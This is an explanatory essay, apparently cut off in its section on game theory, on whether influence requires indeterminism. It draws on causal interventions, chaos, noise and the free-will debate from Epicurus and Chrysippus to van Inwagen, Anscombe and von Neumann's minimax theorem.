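# Does influential action need randomness? Determinism, chaos and noise in brains and machines

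## What influence, determinism, chaos and noise mean

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Indeterminism is the opposite thesis, that at some times more than one future is physically possible. Philosophers since antiquity have asked whether people in a deterministic world could choose freely. Much of that debate concerns responsibility, or whether anyone deserves praise or blame for an act that the distant past had already made certain. A narrower question is whether a system can make a real difference to what happens if the past leaves it only one course. This question applies to a person, a spider or a heating control, and it can be asked without taking a view on blame. Some who answer no have looked to chance events in the brain, or to chaos, for the freedom they think an agent needs. Others think this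 is unnecessary, because a brain can steer events through ordinary physical processes whether or not those processes involve chance.

### The claim and the reply

The claim that influence needs indeterminism comes down to a short argument.

1. To influence an outcome, an agent must be able to do otherwise than it does.
2. A deterministic system can never do otherwise than it does.
3. So an agent that influences outcomes is not a deterministic system.

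Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, defends a strong version, on which an agent must be able to settle by acting whether something will be so, and cannot settle what earlier events have already settled. She contrasts agents with a brick that breaks a window only because somebody threw it, so the causes of the break trace back through the brick to earlier events. When an animal acts, she argues, earlier events may push it one way or another, but the animal itself turns the push into movement. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, points out that, on this view, a deterministic world would contain no agents, not even cows or spiders.

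Her condition requires only that the particular act might not have occurred. A person with overwhelming reasons to do one thing need not have been able to do the opposite. She also grants that chance among particles would not by itself explain agency, since an animal's parts might still determine what the whole animal does.

The reply also fits into numbered steps.

1. Human thought is physical computation: a brain takes in signals, transforms them step by step under physical law, and sends commands to muscles.
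2. Human thought influences events.
3. That influence does not depend on whether the physical steps are deterministic.
4. So a system can influence events without being indeterministic.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, because a defender of the claim can accept the first two steps and conclude that brains must be indeterministic computers. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, an essay against the libertarian view of free will (the view that people choose freely and that determinism is therefore false), goes further than step 3. It argues that an agent controls a choice only by determining it, so indeterminism would reduce the agent's control.

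Much of the disagreement is about what "do otherwise" means. The same essay reports a strict reading from Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who defended libertarian free will in 2025. On their reading, if the choice were replayed with every condition inside and outside the agent exactly the same, a different choice might result. A deterministic system fails that test by definition. On a looser reading, an agent could have done otherwise if it would have done so given different reasons or information, and plenty of deterministic systems pass that test. Premise 2 of the claim is therefore true only on the strict reading. Anyone who adopts that reading still needs to argue for premise 1, that influence requires the ability to do otherwise in the strict sense.

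### Influence as the result of an intervention

"Making a difference" has a fairly exact meaning in the study of causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates them with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat in place, the meat must come out well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = low" and leaving every other equation alone. The meat then comes out rare, so the flame makes a difference to the meat even though the model contains no chance.

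Influence, then, is the difference an agent's action makes to an outcome when the action changes and the rest stays as it was. For two possible actions *a* and *b*,

influence = P(outcome | do(*a*)) − P(outcome | do(*b*)).

The notation do(*a*) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an action set by intervention rather than merely observed. Observation alone can suggest an influence that doesn't exist, as in an example from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A potassium deficiency tends to make a woman eat bananas and also tends to give her migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65 per cent on days when she eats a banana and about 12 per cent on other days. But if she sets her banana-eating by intervention, the chance is 26 per cent either way, so bananas have no influence on her migraines.

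Take a thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C. It has one action, to close or open an electrical contact that runs a heater, and the outcome of interest is whether the room reaches 20 °C within the hour. Suppose that with the contact closed it always does, and with the contact open it never does. Then

P(warm | do(closed)) − P(warm | do(open)) = 1 − 0 = 1,

which is as much influence as a device can have. If somebody leaves a window open on one evening in five, and the heater cannot cope on those evenings, the figure drops to 0.8. Neither calculation has a term for how the contact came to be closed, or for how likely it was to close. On a cold evening the thermostat's rule permits only one action, and its influence over the room is 1 all the same.

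Causal modellers can ask what would have happened had a contact been open, even if the laws of nature ruled that out, and they picture this supposition in more than one way. The philosopher David Lewis thought of it as a minor "miracle" that alters one event and lets the laws run on from there. James Woodward thinks of a separate process that sets the variable from outside, as a coin flip does when it assigns patients to treatment in a drug trial. An opponent of determinism can accept every number above and still object that a brick has influence in this sense too. Steward's agents must also be the source of their own actions, which the formula does not measure.

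### Determinism, fate and prediction

Fatalism is the doctrine that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In the formula, this means that influence is zero, because the outcome has the same probability whichever action is taken. Determinism is the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature permit only one action and one outcome, which leaves open whether a different action would have changed the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats the two doctrines as clearly separable, provided that the will of the gods can be separated from the laws of nature.

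Strictly, determinism is a thesis about the whole world. The state of the solar system a month ago did not guarantee that light from Sirius would reach a stargazer's eye tonight, because that light was still outside the solar system. When engineers call a device deterministic, they mean only that the same internal state and the same inputs always lead to the same next state. A thermostat can be deterministic in this sense even if the world as a whole is not.

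Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic, and quantum mechanics does not settle the question. Its central law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic on the usual understanding. Chance enters with the further postulate that measurement makes the quantum state "collapse" at random into one result. Many-worlds interpretations do without the collapse. David Bohm's 1952 theory gives every particle a definite position and a deterministic law of motion. It matches the standard predictions of non-relativistic quantum mechanics, but physicists have not yet extended it satisfactorily to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics. Even classical mechanics may not be fully deterministic. The philosopher John Norton described a frictionless dome on which a ball at rest may begin to slide at any moment, in any direction, without breaking Newton's laws, although critics doubt that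 such a dome counts as a Newtonian system.

Predictability differs from determinism because it depends on whether a given observer, with limited data and computing power, can foretell what a system will do. Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated the two in 1820, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could compute the whole future. Karl Popper even defined determinism by predictability. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism, the two have no logical connection for any finite observer inside the world. Radioactive decay shows that prediction is possible without determinism. On the standard view, no fact about a radium atom fixes when it will decay, yet physicists can forecast very accurately what share of a large sample will decay within a century. Chaos provides the reverse case, determinism without prediction.

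### Chaos

Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Each state in a chaotic model has exactly one successor, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) rejects the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that chaos refutes determinism. Specialists have not agreed on a precise definition, but growing differences are not enough on their own. A chaotic system also repeatedly folds its states back into a limited range. Repeated multiplication by 1.1 drives nearby numbers apart too, but it is not chaotic because the numbers grow towards infinity.

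An example of a deterministic rule is to replace a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 and follows the rule exactly will get the same series.

Now suppose an observer measures the start as 0.3000001, an error of one ten-millionth. Each step multiplies a small error at *x* by about 4|1 − 2*x*|, the steepness of the rule at that point. This factor is almost 4 near 0 or 1 and close to zero near 0.5, so errors near 0.5 shrink. The error in this example goes from 1 ten-millionth to 1.6, then 4.4, 1.3 and 5.2.

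Over a long run, errors grow by an average factor of exactly 2 per step, for almost every starting point. This follows from substituting *x* = sin²(π*y*), which turns the rule into "double *y* and drop the whole-number part". The University of Minnesota's *Dynamical Systems* (2023) lecture computes the error growth of this simpler rule as a factor of 2 at every step. Mathematicians usually state the rate as a Lyapunov exponent λ, where an error δ grows to roughly δe^(λ*t*) after *t* steps. Here λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

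Twenty-three doublings multiply an error by about 8.4 million, so an initial error of one part in ten million grows to 0.84, nearly the full width of the range. The forecast is then no better than a guess. Better instruments help little, because making the measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only ten steps.

The Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a fixed factor. Here the factor is two, so the Lyapunov time for this rule is one step. Many authors use the factor e, about 2.718, which would make it 1.44 steps. By that convention, the Solar System's Lyapunov time is about five million years, which is why astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead even though the system is chaotic. The weather's Lyapunov time is far shorter, but forecasters run their models from many slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which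 it rains, and tomorrow's forecast is still useful.

### Noise, randomness and four devices

Noise is variation in a system that its inputs and the model in use do not explain, whatever the physical source. This definition is deliberately relative to a model. The course notes *Causal Modeling* explain that noise enters a causal model through variables whose own causes the modeller could not or did not include. The open window was noise in this sense. Adding a variable for the forgetful person who opened it would reduce the model's noise without changing the physics of the room.

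So finding noise in a system does not establish that the system is indeterministic. Persi Diaconis and colleagues showed in 2007 that a coin toss, which looks like pure chance, gives the same result each time if its starting conditions are controlled closely enough. How random a system looks can also depend on how coarsely it is observed. The encyclopedia's determinism entry describes a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle in it. A record of which quarter of the table holds the ball, taken every thirty seconds, looks random, but a record of which two-centimetre square holds it, taken ten times a second, does not. Patrick Suppes argued from theorems of this kind that for some processes no number of observations could decide between a deterministic and an indeterministic description. John Winnie accepted the theorems but disputed the conclusion.

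Influence varies independently of determinism, chaos and noise. Suppose two kinds of switch could be connected to the heater, each by a wire that is either intact or cut. One switch is the thermostat. The other contains a speck of radioactive material and a detector, and closes its contact if an atom decays in a given second, which is a matter of physical chance on the standard reading of quantum mechanics. The outcome of interest is again a warm room within the hour, with the windows shut.

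| Device | How it sets its contact | P(warm \| do(closed)) | P(warm \| do(open)) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, wire sound | Deterministic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thermostat, wire cut | Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay switch, wire sound | Random | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decay switch, wire cut | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a device has influence depends on the wire, not on what triggers the device. The thermostat is still better at heating a room than the decay switch, because it closes its contact when the room is cold, while the decay switch acts regardless of the temperature. To *control* an outcome, a device must have influence and also fit its actions to the circumstances.

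When a computer needs something that behaves like the decay switch, it usually uses arithmetic. A deterministic rule and a starting number, the seed, produce a pseudo-random sequence, which looks random to anyone who doesn't have the seed. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, and so on through all sixteen possible values before it repeats. The pattern is easy to spot because odd and even numbers alternate. Cryptographers build generators that are much harder to predict. Anyone who could predict the output of the Blum–Micali generator, for example, could provably also solve the discrete logarithm problem, for which no efficient method on ordinary computers is known. But anyone who has the seed can still predict every digit. Replacing the radioactive speck in the decay switch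 with such a generator would not change the figures in the table.

### Which premises are in dispute

Philosophers have argued most about premise 2, that a deterministic system cannot do otherwise. The consequence argument defends it on the ground that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature. Compatibilists, who hold that free choice can exist in a deterministic world, mostly attack it using the looser reading of "do otherwise", though some reject premise 1 instead. Since 2006, decision theorists have also attacked premise 2, using programs that work out what would follow from each option before a fixed rule selects one. The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* rejects it too, on the ground that a physically deterministic world can still be indeterministic at the level of agents. Steward, like Potter and Mitchell, defends the claim with open alternatives in the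 strict sense.

Game theorists have mostly not addressed either premise. They ask when a random choice serves a decision-maker better than a fixed one, and such cases would show that randomness can be useful to an agent, not that influence requires it. Neuroscience bears on the conclusion, because if influential agents must be indeterministic, and people are influential, then brains must contain indeterminism that affects behaviour. Measurements of noise in neurons and experiments that try to predict choices from earlier brain activity are relevant to whether they do. Finding chaos would not establish such indeterminism, and a textbook chapter from the Santa Fe Institute reports that researchers have long struggled to demonstrate chaos in psychophysiological recordings.

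Digital machines challenge premise 1 and step 3 of the reply (that influence does not depend on whether the physical steps are deterministic). A program that runs on fixed rules and pseudo-random numbers cannot do otherwise in the strict sense. If it still changes what happens in the world, a defender of the claim has to say either that the program is not an agent or that "influence" in premise 1 means more than the formula measures.

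## Why action was thought to need an open future, from Epicurus to the 1980s

The oldest surviving arguments that action needs an open future start from logic rather than physics. If every statement is either true or false, then "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or already false, and was so ten thousand years ago. Nobody can change the past, so nobody can now change whether the battle will happen, and planning for it seems pointless. Aristotle, who discussed the example in the fourth century BCE, thought this conclusion obviously wrong, because people deliberate and bring about things that would not have happened otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, he is most commonly read as denying that such statements are true or false in advance.

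### The swerve

Epicurus, who founded a school in Athens around 306 BCE, agreed with Aristotle about logic but also changed the physics he took from Democritus. He thought a statement about a future event could already be true only if sufficient causes of that event already existed, so an open future required events without such causes. He held that everything consists of atoms moving through empty space. Democritus had explained the atoms' movements entirely by earlier motions and collisions. Epicurus added the swerve, a tiny sideways movement that happens at no fixed time or place.

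The fullest account comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who used the swerve to explain two things in *De Rerum Natura* (1916 translation). Without it, atoms would fall straight down like raindrops and never collide to form anything, and animals could not move where they want to go. As evidence that animals can, he pointed to racehorses, which surge forward a moment after the starting gate opens because the movement has to spread from the mind through the whole body. But any body with many parts to set in motion would show a delay like this, even a deterministic one. The horses are evidence that the movement starts inside the animal, but not that it starts by chance.

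Scholars still disagree about how the swerve was meant to help. Some think swerves in the mind let a person choose otherwise, while others think they free a person's character from heredity and upbringing. David Sedley proposed that they leave room for a self that can move its own atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises problems for all of these views. If someone has decided to accept a job and is reaching for the phone, a burst of swerves might make him start singing instead, and it is hard to see how that makes him freer.

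On another reading, the swerve plays no part in decisions and only keeps the future open, so that statements about it are not yet true. That openness might then have nothing to do with anyone's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism describes a hypothetical world that runs deterministically except that, once every thousand years in a region a thousand light years in radius, particles appear from nowhere. Determinism is false in that world, but worries about free action are unchanged.

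### The Idle Argument

Cicero's dialogue *De Fato* (44 BCE; 1942 translation) records an argument that philosophers called "idle" because anyone who accepted it would do nothing.

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated to do one or the other.
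4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic Chrysippus, who led his school in the third century BCE, had good reason to worry about this because he was a thorough determinist. Gellius (1927), in *Noctes Atticae*, reports that he defined fate as an eternal, unbroken chain of consequences. Chrysippus answered by rejecting the first two steps. He held that some outcomes are "simple" and will happen whatever anyone does, as every mortal will die at some time. (Cicero's example is the day of Socrates's death, which O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls inapt, since the day depended on what Socrates did.) Other outcomes are fated together with the acts that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has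 an opponent.

Chrysippus's point goes straight into the formula for influence. Suppose the illness always kills untreated patients and a doctor always cures it. Suppose also that this patient's call to the doctor has been certain since the beginning of time. Then her recovery has been certain too, and yet

P(recovery | do(call)) − P(recovery | do(not call)) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The Idle Argument works only if this figure is zero. It seems plausible because "whether or not" is ambiguous. If she will recover, there is no actual future in which she doesn't, but it does not follow that she would have recovered had she stayed in bed and called nobody. Chrysippus in effect separated influence from indeterminism about 2,200 years ago, and nothing in the later debate has undone this. His point also applies to thinking. Someone who accepts a job after weighing it up might not have accepted it otherwise,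 even if they were certain to weigh it up.

However, a well-known Stoic comparison likens people to a dog tied to a cart. The dog can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. Taken literally, this suggests that people have no influence over where they end up. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that Chrysippus probably meant only that nobody can defy fate, since even the attempt would be fated.

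Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BCE, argued on different grounds that not everything happens through earlier causes. If it did, all events would belong to one connected web and happen by necessity, so nothing would be in our power, yet something is. He also argued that Epicurus had not needed the swerve. The Epicureans could have said that the mind moves itself, and that the cause of a voluntary movement is its own nature rather than an earlier event outside it. O'Keefe notes that Carneades was a sceptic who argued for positions he probably did not hold.

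Chrysippus explained what is in our power by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, an impression from outside prompts a person to act, but how the person responds depends on the person. Carneades would have replied that the cylinder did not choose its shape. That dispute is about whether the patient could have refrained from calling the doctor, and it doesn't address whether her call cured her.

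### Laplace's intelligence and Hume's prisoner

Laplace imagined an all-knowing intelligence in his 1814 essay on probability. The idea gave determinism its modern form, in which the causes of an act are the complete state of the universe at an earlier time and the laws of physics. In principle, the intelligence could work out a person's whole life from the state of the world a century before her birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the resulting worry to discovering that one is a marionette.

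How alarming this is depends partly on which causes one describes. The same entry considers Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because the game has started, he enjoyed last Saturday and he is thirsty. These look like his reasons for going. The state of the world in 1900 seems to have nothing to do with him, although under determinism it fixes his trip just as firmly. Most deterministic laws in physics also run in both directions, so the state of the world today fixes the past as surely as the past fixes today. This somewhat weakens the idea that the past controls what people do, though it doesn't let anyone change the past.

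David Hume had already argued in 1748 that liberty and necessity do not conflict. He defined liberty as the power to act or not act according to one's will, which everyone has unless they are imprisoned in chains. He used necessity to mean only regular succession and the habit of expecting one event after another. People rely on such regularities in each other's behaviour. Hume's example is a prisoner with no money for bribes, who infers from his gaoler's character, as well as from the walls, that he cannot escape. Hume added that we could learn nothing about a person from an act that did not come from something lasting in their character, and could neither praise nor blame them for it.

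### Chance proposes, the will selects

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, called this kind of reconciliation an evasion. In an 1884 lecture at Harvard, he asked his audience to imagine the universe running once with him walking home along Divinity Avenue, then being wound back and running again with him taking Oxford Street. He said nobody looking at the two histories afterwards could tell which one was impossible. James was willing to call this openness chance, a word that most defenders of free will avoided.

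James had suggested another use for chance in an 1880 essay. He wrote that new ideas arise as accidental variations in an unstable brain, much as variations arise in Darwin's account of evolution, and that the surroundings then confirm them or weed them out. Later writers combined these thoughts into a two-stage picture of choice, in which chance first produces possible actions and the will then compares them and selects one that fits the person's character and reasons. James did not confine chance to the first stage, since in the example of the two streets the choice itself is open.

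Suppose each idea from the first stage has a quality drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, and the will always picks the best. One idea averages 0.5. The best of *n* ideas averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the best of three averages 0.75 and the best of nine averages 0.9. The agent does better with more variety, even if the selection is fully deterministic. But a pseudo-random generator, which is also deterministic, would produce the same averages. The agent benefits because the ideas differ and some of them are good, whether or not the past had already fixed which ones would turn up.

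The two-stage picture lets a person do otherwise in the strict sense, because a different idea might have occurred to her. But she does not control which ideas occur to her, so the openness comes before she does anything.

### Hobart and Anscombe

Dickinson Miller, a former student of James, wrote the best-known attack on the hope that chance makes people free. He published it in *Mind* under the name R. E. Hobart. In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, Hobart (1934) claims that any slight swerve from determinism would be a loss of freedom. He does not claim that determinism is true, and allows that there may be such swerves here and there.

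Hobart argues that to act freely is to be the author of the act, which means that what a person is like and what she cares about determine it. If a volition has no such source, it is as though a demon had put it into her mind, or her legs had sprung up and carried her somewhere she did not want to go. He compares people who attribute the decision to an inner self, separate from all her wishes and habits, to villagers who listened to a careful explanation of a steam locomotive and then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. The inner self would also have to decide somehow, so we would have to ask again where the decision came from.

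Hobart, who summarizes his view as "Determinism is free will expressed in the passive voice," explains "could have done otherwise" in terms of what would happen under certain conditions. A person has the power to lift a lamp if the lamp will rise when they grasp it and pull upward. Similarly, a person had the power to will otherwise if they would have willed otherwise had they wanted to. Powers of this sort consist in laws, so a world without laws would have no such powers.

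By then quantum mechanics had given new hope to people who thought action needed an open future. Erwin Schrödinger, who had discovered its central equation, thought this hope was an illusion. In a 1936 piece reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Indeterminism and Free Will*, he pointed out that when the same person reacts differently on two occasions that seem alike, we look for a real difference between them, including in the person's mood or character, and do not usually conclude that nothing explains the change.

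Hobart's argument has a gap because he treats a volition that nothing determines as one that comes from nothing. Elizabeth Anscombe challenged that step in her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Causality and Determination*. She argued that an effect comes from its cause, but that the cause need not make it inevitable. A person can catch a disease from a neighbour even if most people with the same exposure stay healthy. She also described a bomb wired to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. Nothing determines in advance whether the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if it does, the cause of the explosion is clear. The decay switch that turned on the heater is the same kind of case.

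Most philosophers of causation now accept probabilistic causes. If they and Anscombe are right, a choice can come from a person's reasons without being guaranteed by them. This helps libertarians about free will considerably, because they no longer have to choose between saying that an act was determined and saying that it came from nowhere. Anscombe thought freedom did require physical indeterminism, since she could not see how movements fixed by processes outside a person's control could be free. She also said that indeterminism was not enough, because a free agent, unlike a radium atom, has the power to act according to an idea. Her account of causes supports neither claim. It allows causes to influence an effect without determining it, but is also compatible with influence in a deterministic world.

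### The consequence argument

The modern case for the claim that determinism rules out choice is Carneades' argument with its logic made explicit. Van Inwagen (1983), in *Three Arguments for incompatibilism*, reasons that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past. We can alter neither, so we cannot alter their consequences. His most discussed version uses a special operator. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Two rules govern it, in the form The Information Philosopher gives:

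- Alpha: if *p* is necessarily true, then N*p*.
- Beta: if N*p*, and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

Alpha is hard to dispute, as nobody has a choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4. Beta transfers "no choice about" from one fact to another. If nobody has a choice about a volcano erupting, and nobody has a choice about the fact that an eruption will bury the village, then it seems nobody has a choice about the village being buried.

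Let *H* be the complete state of the world a million years ago, *L* the laws of nature, and *P* the fact that the patient calls her doctor.

1. Necessarily, if *H* and *L*, then *P*. (This is what determinism implies.)
2. Necessarily, if *H*, then if *L* then *P*. (From 1, by rearrangement.)
3. No one has a choice about whether, if *H*, then if *L* then *P*. (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. No one has a choice about *H*.
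5. No one has a choice about whether, if *L*, then *P*. (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. No one has a choice about *L*.
7. No one has a choice about *P*. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

"No one" includes the patient. The same steps work for any act whatever.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in Beta, using a counterexample that Bajić discusses. Together with Alpha, Beta implies that if nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about the two combined. Suppose nobody tossed a coin, although somebody could have. Nobody could have made it land heads, so nobody had a choice about the fact that it did not land heads. The same goes for tails. But somebody did have a choice about the combined fact that it landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have made that false. Van Inwagen accepted in 2000 that Beta had a problem, according to the lecture notes *The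 Consequence Argument*.

He repaired the argument by tightening N, so that nobody has a choice about *p* only if nobody could have done anything after which *p* might have been false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. *How to Make Beta Better* uses a logic of "what would have happened if" to argue that the revised argument, unlike the original, is valid. If it is valid, the remaining question is whether its premises are true.

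### What "could have done otherwise" holds fixed

Compatibilists have mostly answered by explaining "choice" differently. On Hobart's conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore had also explored in 1912, the patient had a choice about calling if she would have refrained had she wanted to. Step 4 is then true, because no amount of wanting would have changed the distant past, and step 6 is true for the same reason. But the conclusion is false, because she would not have called if she had wanted not to. If the analysis is right, Beta leads from truths to a falsehood, and a compatibilist can reject it. Van Inwagen thought Beta more obviously right than the analysis.

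There is a better-known problem with the analysis. Suppose a hypnotist has made a woman unable to want to go for a walk. It may still be true that she would go if she wanted to, but she is hardly free to go. Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, accepts this objection and suggests that when we ask what a person could have done, we should hold her outside circumstances fixed and let her desires and values vary. The hypnotist counts as an outside circumstance, so the woman could not have gone for a walk. Knowles supports this with the excuse "anyone would have done the same", which works if it means anyone in that situation, but not if it means anyone in that situation with exactly the same character and wishes.

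The other main reply, from David Lewis in 1981, is about what the premises about the past and the laws mean. Suppose someone at home this evening says, "If I had gone to the party, I would have received an invitation yesterday." She is saying what else would have been different, not that her going would have caused the invitation. Similarly, a determinist can say that if the patient had not called, something earlier, or some law, would have been different, without saying that the patient has the power to change the past or break a law. Lewis himself held that a law would have been different. On his account, a minor "miracle" would have occurred shortly before the patient refrained from calling, and her refraining would not have caused it.

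The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on determinism describes a claim of this kind as intuitively unpalatable, and many readers will agree, because an ability that one can exercise only if physics is slightly different seems strange. Knowles answers that our inability to change the past does not settle whether we should hold the past fixed when we ask what someone could do. In some possible histories, that person acts otherwise and the past was different. He grants that holding the whole situation fixed is a sensible default, so compatibilists need a reason for leaving part of it out. That seems a fair view of the argument, since van Inwagen's premises are very plausible if "could" means "could with every earlier detail the same", and the question is why free choice should require the ability to act otherwise in that sense.

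Influence does not require the ability to do otherwise, because the formula has no term for what produced the act. Even if van Inwagen is right at every step and the patient has no choice about calling her doctor, whether she lives still depends on her call. So the consequence argument does not support premise 1 of the original claim, that influence requires this ability.

### The luck objection

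Van Inwagen recognised that Beta is a problem for libertarians too. Suppose a woman's reasons cause her to tell the truth but do not guarantee it. She has no choice, at that moment, about having those reasons. If nothing settles whether the reasons will lead to the act, it seems she has no choice about that either. Beta then implies that she has no choice about telling the truth. Van Inwagen called this family of arguments the *Mind* argument, after the journal that had published Hobart and several others. He continued to believe in free will but admitted that he could not explain how it was possible.

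The luck objection reaches a similar result without Beta.

1. If a choice is undetermined in the strict sense, the same person with the same reasons, character, effort and thoughts might choose either way.
2. So nothing about her before the choice accounts for her choosing one way rather than the other.
3. If nothing about her accounts for that difference, the difference is a matter of chance.
4. Nobody controls what is a matter of chance.
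5. So she does not control which way she chooses.

Van Inwagen later illustrated this with a thought experiment. God returns the universe a thousand times to the moment before the woman speaks, and she tells the truth in about half of the replays. If we were about to watch one more replay, we would find it hard not to think that what she does next will be a matter of chance.

Anscombe's view of causes provides a partial answer. Whichever way the woman chooses, her choice has a cause in her, because she had reasons for honesty and reasons for lying. A libertarian can therefore deny that an undetermined choice is an accident like a twitch. But this doesn't explain why one set of reasons won on this occasion and not the other. Robert Kane, who suggested that chaos in the brain could amplify microscopic chance, replied that in a torn decision the person is trying to do both things and succeeds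 at one of them. Others, including Steward, reject step 2 or step 4 by arguing that the agent has a power to settle the matter herself, and Mitchell and List have since developed further accounts. The disagreement is about steps 2 and 4, and hardly anyone disputes step 1, which only spells out what strict openness means.

### A noisy intention

Hobart's claim that chance takes away control can be put in numbers. Suppose an agent is equally likely to intend to press a button or to intend not to press it. Her intention then amounts to one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. Noise between her intention and her hand makes her do the opposite of what she intended 10 per cent of the time.

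The amount that the act reveals about the intention is the uncertainty about the act beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains once the intention is known:

information = 1 − [−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9] = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit.

An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information because nobody can tell from the acts which ones the noise flipped. To recover every intention, an observer would need another 0.47 bit per act, on average, to identify the errors.

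The influence of the intention on the act falls more slowly. Intending to press gives a 90 per cent chance of pressing and intending not to press gives a 10 per cent chance, so the influence is the difference, 0.8.

| Acts flipped | Information about the intention (bits) | Influence of intention on act |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
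| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the button works a lamp, the influence of pressing on the lamp is 1 in every row. At 50 per cent the agent's hand still has complete power over the lamp, and she has none over her hand. (If noise flipped *every* act, the information would return to one bit but the influence would be −1, because she would always do the opposite of what she intended. So information alone is not a measure of control.)

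These figures support Hobart's view of noise that comes between intention and act. They would be the same whether the noise came from a quantum event or from a loose nerve connection that obeyed deterministic laws, provided it flipped acts at the same rate and without regard to the intention. They do not count against chance that enters earlier, in James's first stage, where it can change which intention the agent forms while her act still reflects that intention perfectly.

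In the luck objection, chance comes between her reasons and her intention. If her reasons clearly favour one option, and noise makes her form the opposite intention one time in ten, the same calculation applies one step earlier and she loses control over her choice. When her reasons are evenly balanced, as in Kane's torn decisions, noise cannot make her choose an option they favour less, so it does not reduce her control. But it is hard to see how it adds any.

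Incompatibilists and compatibilists can accept every number in the table and still disagree about moral responsibility. The woman hypnotised into wanting to stay at home acts on that want without error, so the influence of her intention on her act is 1, yet few people would hold her responsible for staying in. An incompatibilist thinks that everyone in a deterministic world is in her position, with the distant past in place of the hypnotist. A compatibilist such as Knowles replies that the hypnotist compels her from outside, while ordinary people's wishes are their own.

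## When random choice helps a decision-maker: results and disputes, 1928 to 2014

Noise between an intention and an act reduces an agent's control, but in some games a player does best to make the choice itself by flipping a coin. The simplest such game is matching pennies. Ann and Bob each put a penny on the table, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the pennies match, Ann wins Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob wins Ann's.

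Whichever side Ann fixes on, a Bob who can foresee it will show the other. Suppose instead that she shows heads with probability *p* and he shows heads with probability *q*. Her average winnings per round, in pennies, are the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which works out as

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

If she shows heads more often, with *p* = 0.6, and Bob notices, he can show tails every time and win a fifth of a penny per round on average. Only *p* = 1/2 makes the first factor zero, so that she breaks even on average whatever he does.

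In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers games with two players and finitely many options in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Every such game has a value if both players may use mixed strategies (plans that pick among actions with set probabilities). One player can guarantee at least that value on average, and the other can keep her from averaging more. In matching pennies, if both players must use fixed choices, whoever reveals a choice first loses a penny. With mixed strategies, revealing a strategy first no longer hurts. The value of matching pennies is zero, so Ann can announce that she will toss a fair coin and still break even on average, provided Bob cannot foresee how each toss will land.

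Tossing a coin earns Ann an average of zero, whether her opponent can read her mind or plays badly. If Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time out of habit and never adapts, she gives up the average of a fifth of a penny per round that she could win by always showing heads.

The formula for influence shows what a coin does here. With Bob's chances held fixed, Ann's influence on whether the pennies match is

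P(match | do(heads)) − P(match | do(tails)) = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

When Bob always shows heads, Ann's influence is 1, and her choice decides who wins. When he tosses a fair coin, her influence is 0, and her choice doesn't affect her chance of winning. Tossing the coin therefore protects Bob by removing Ann's influence. It doesn't increase his own influence, which depends in the same way on how she plays.

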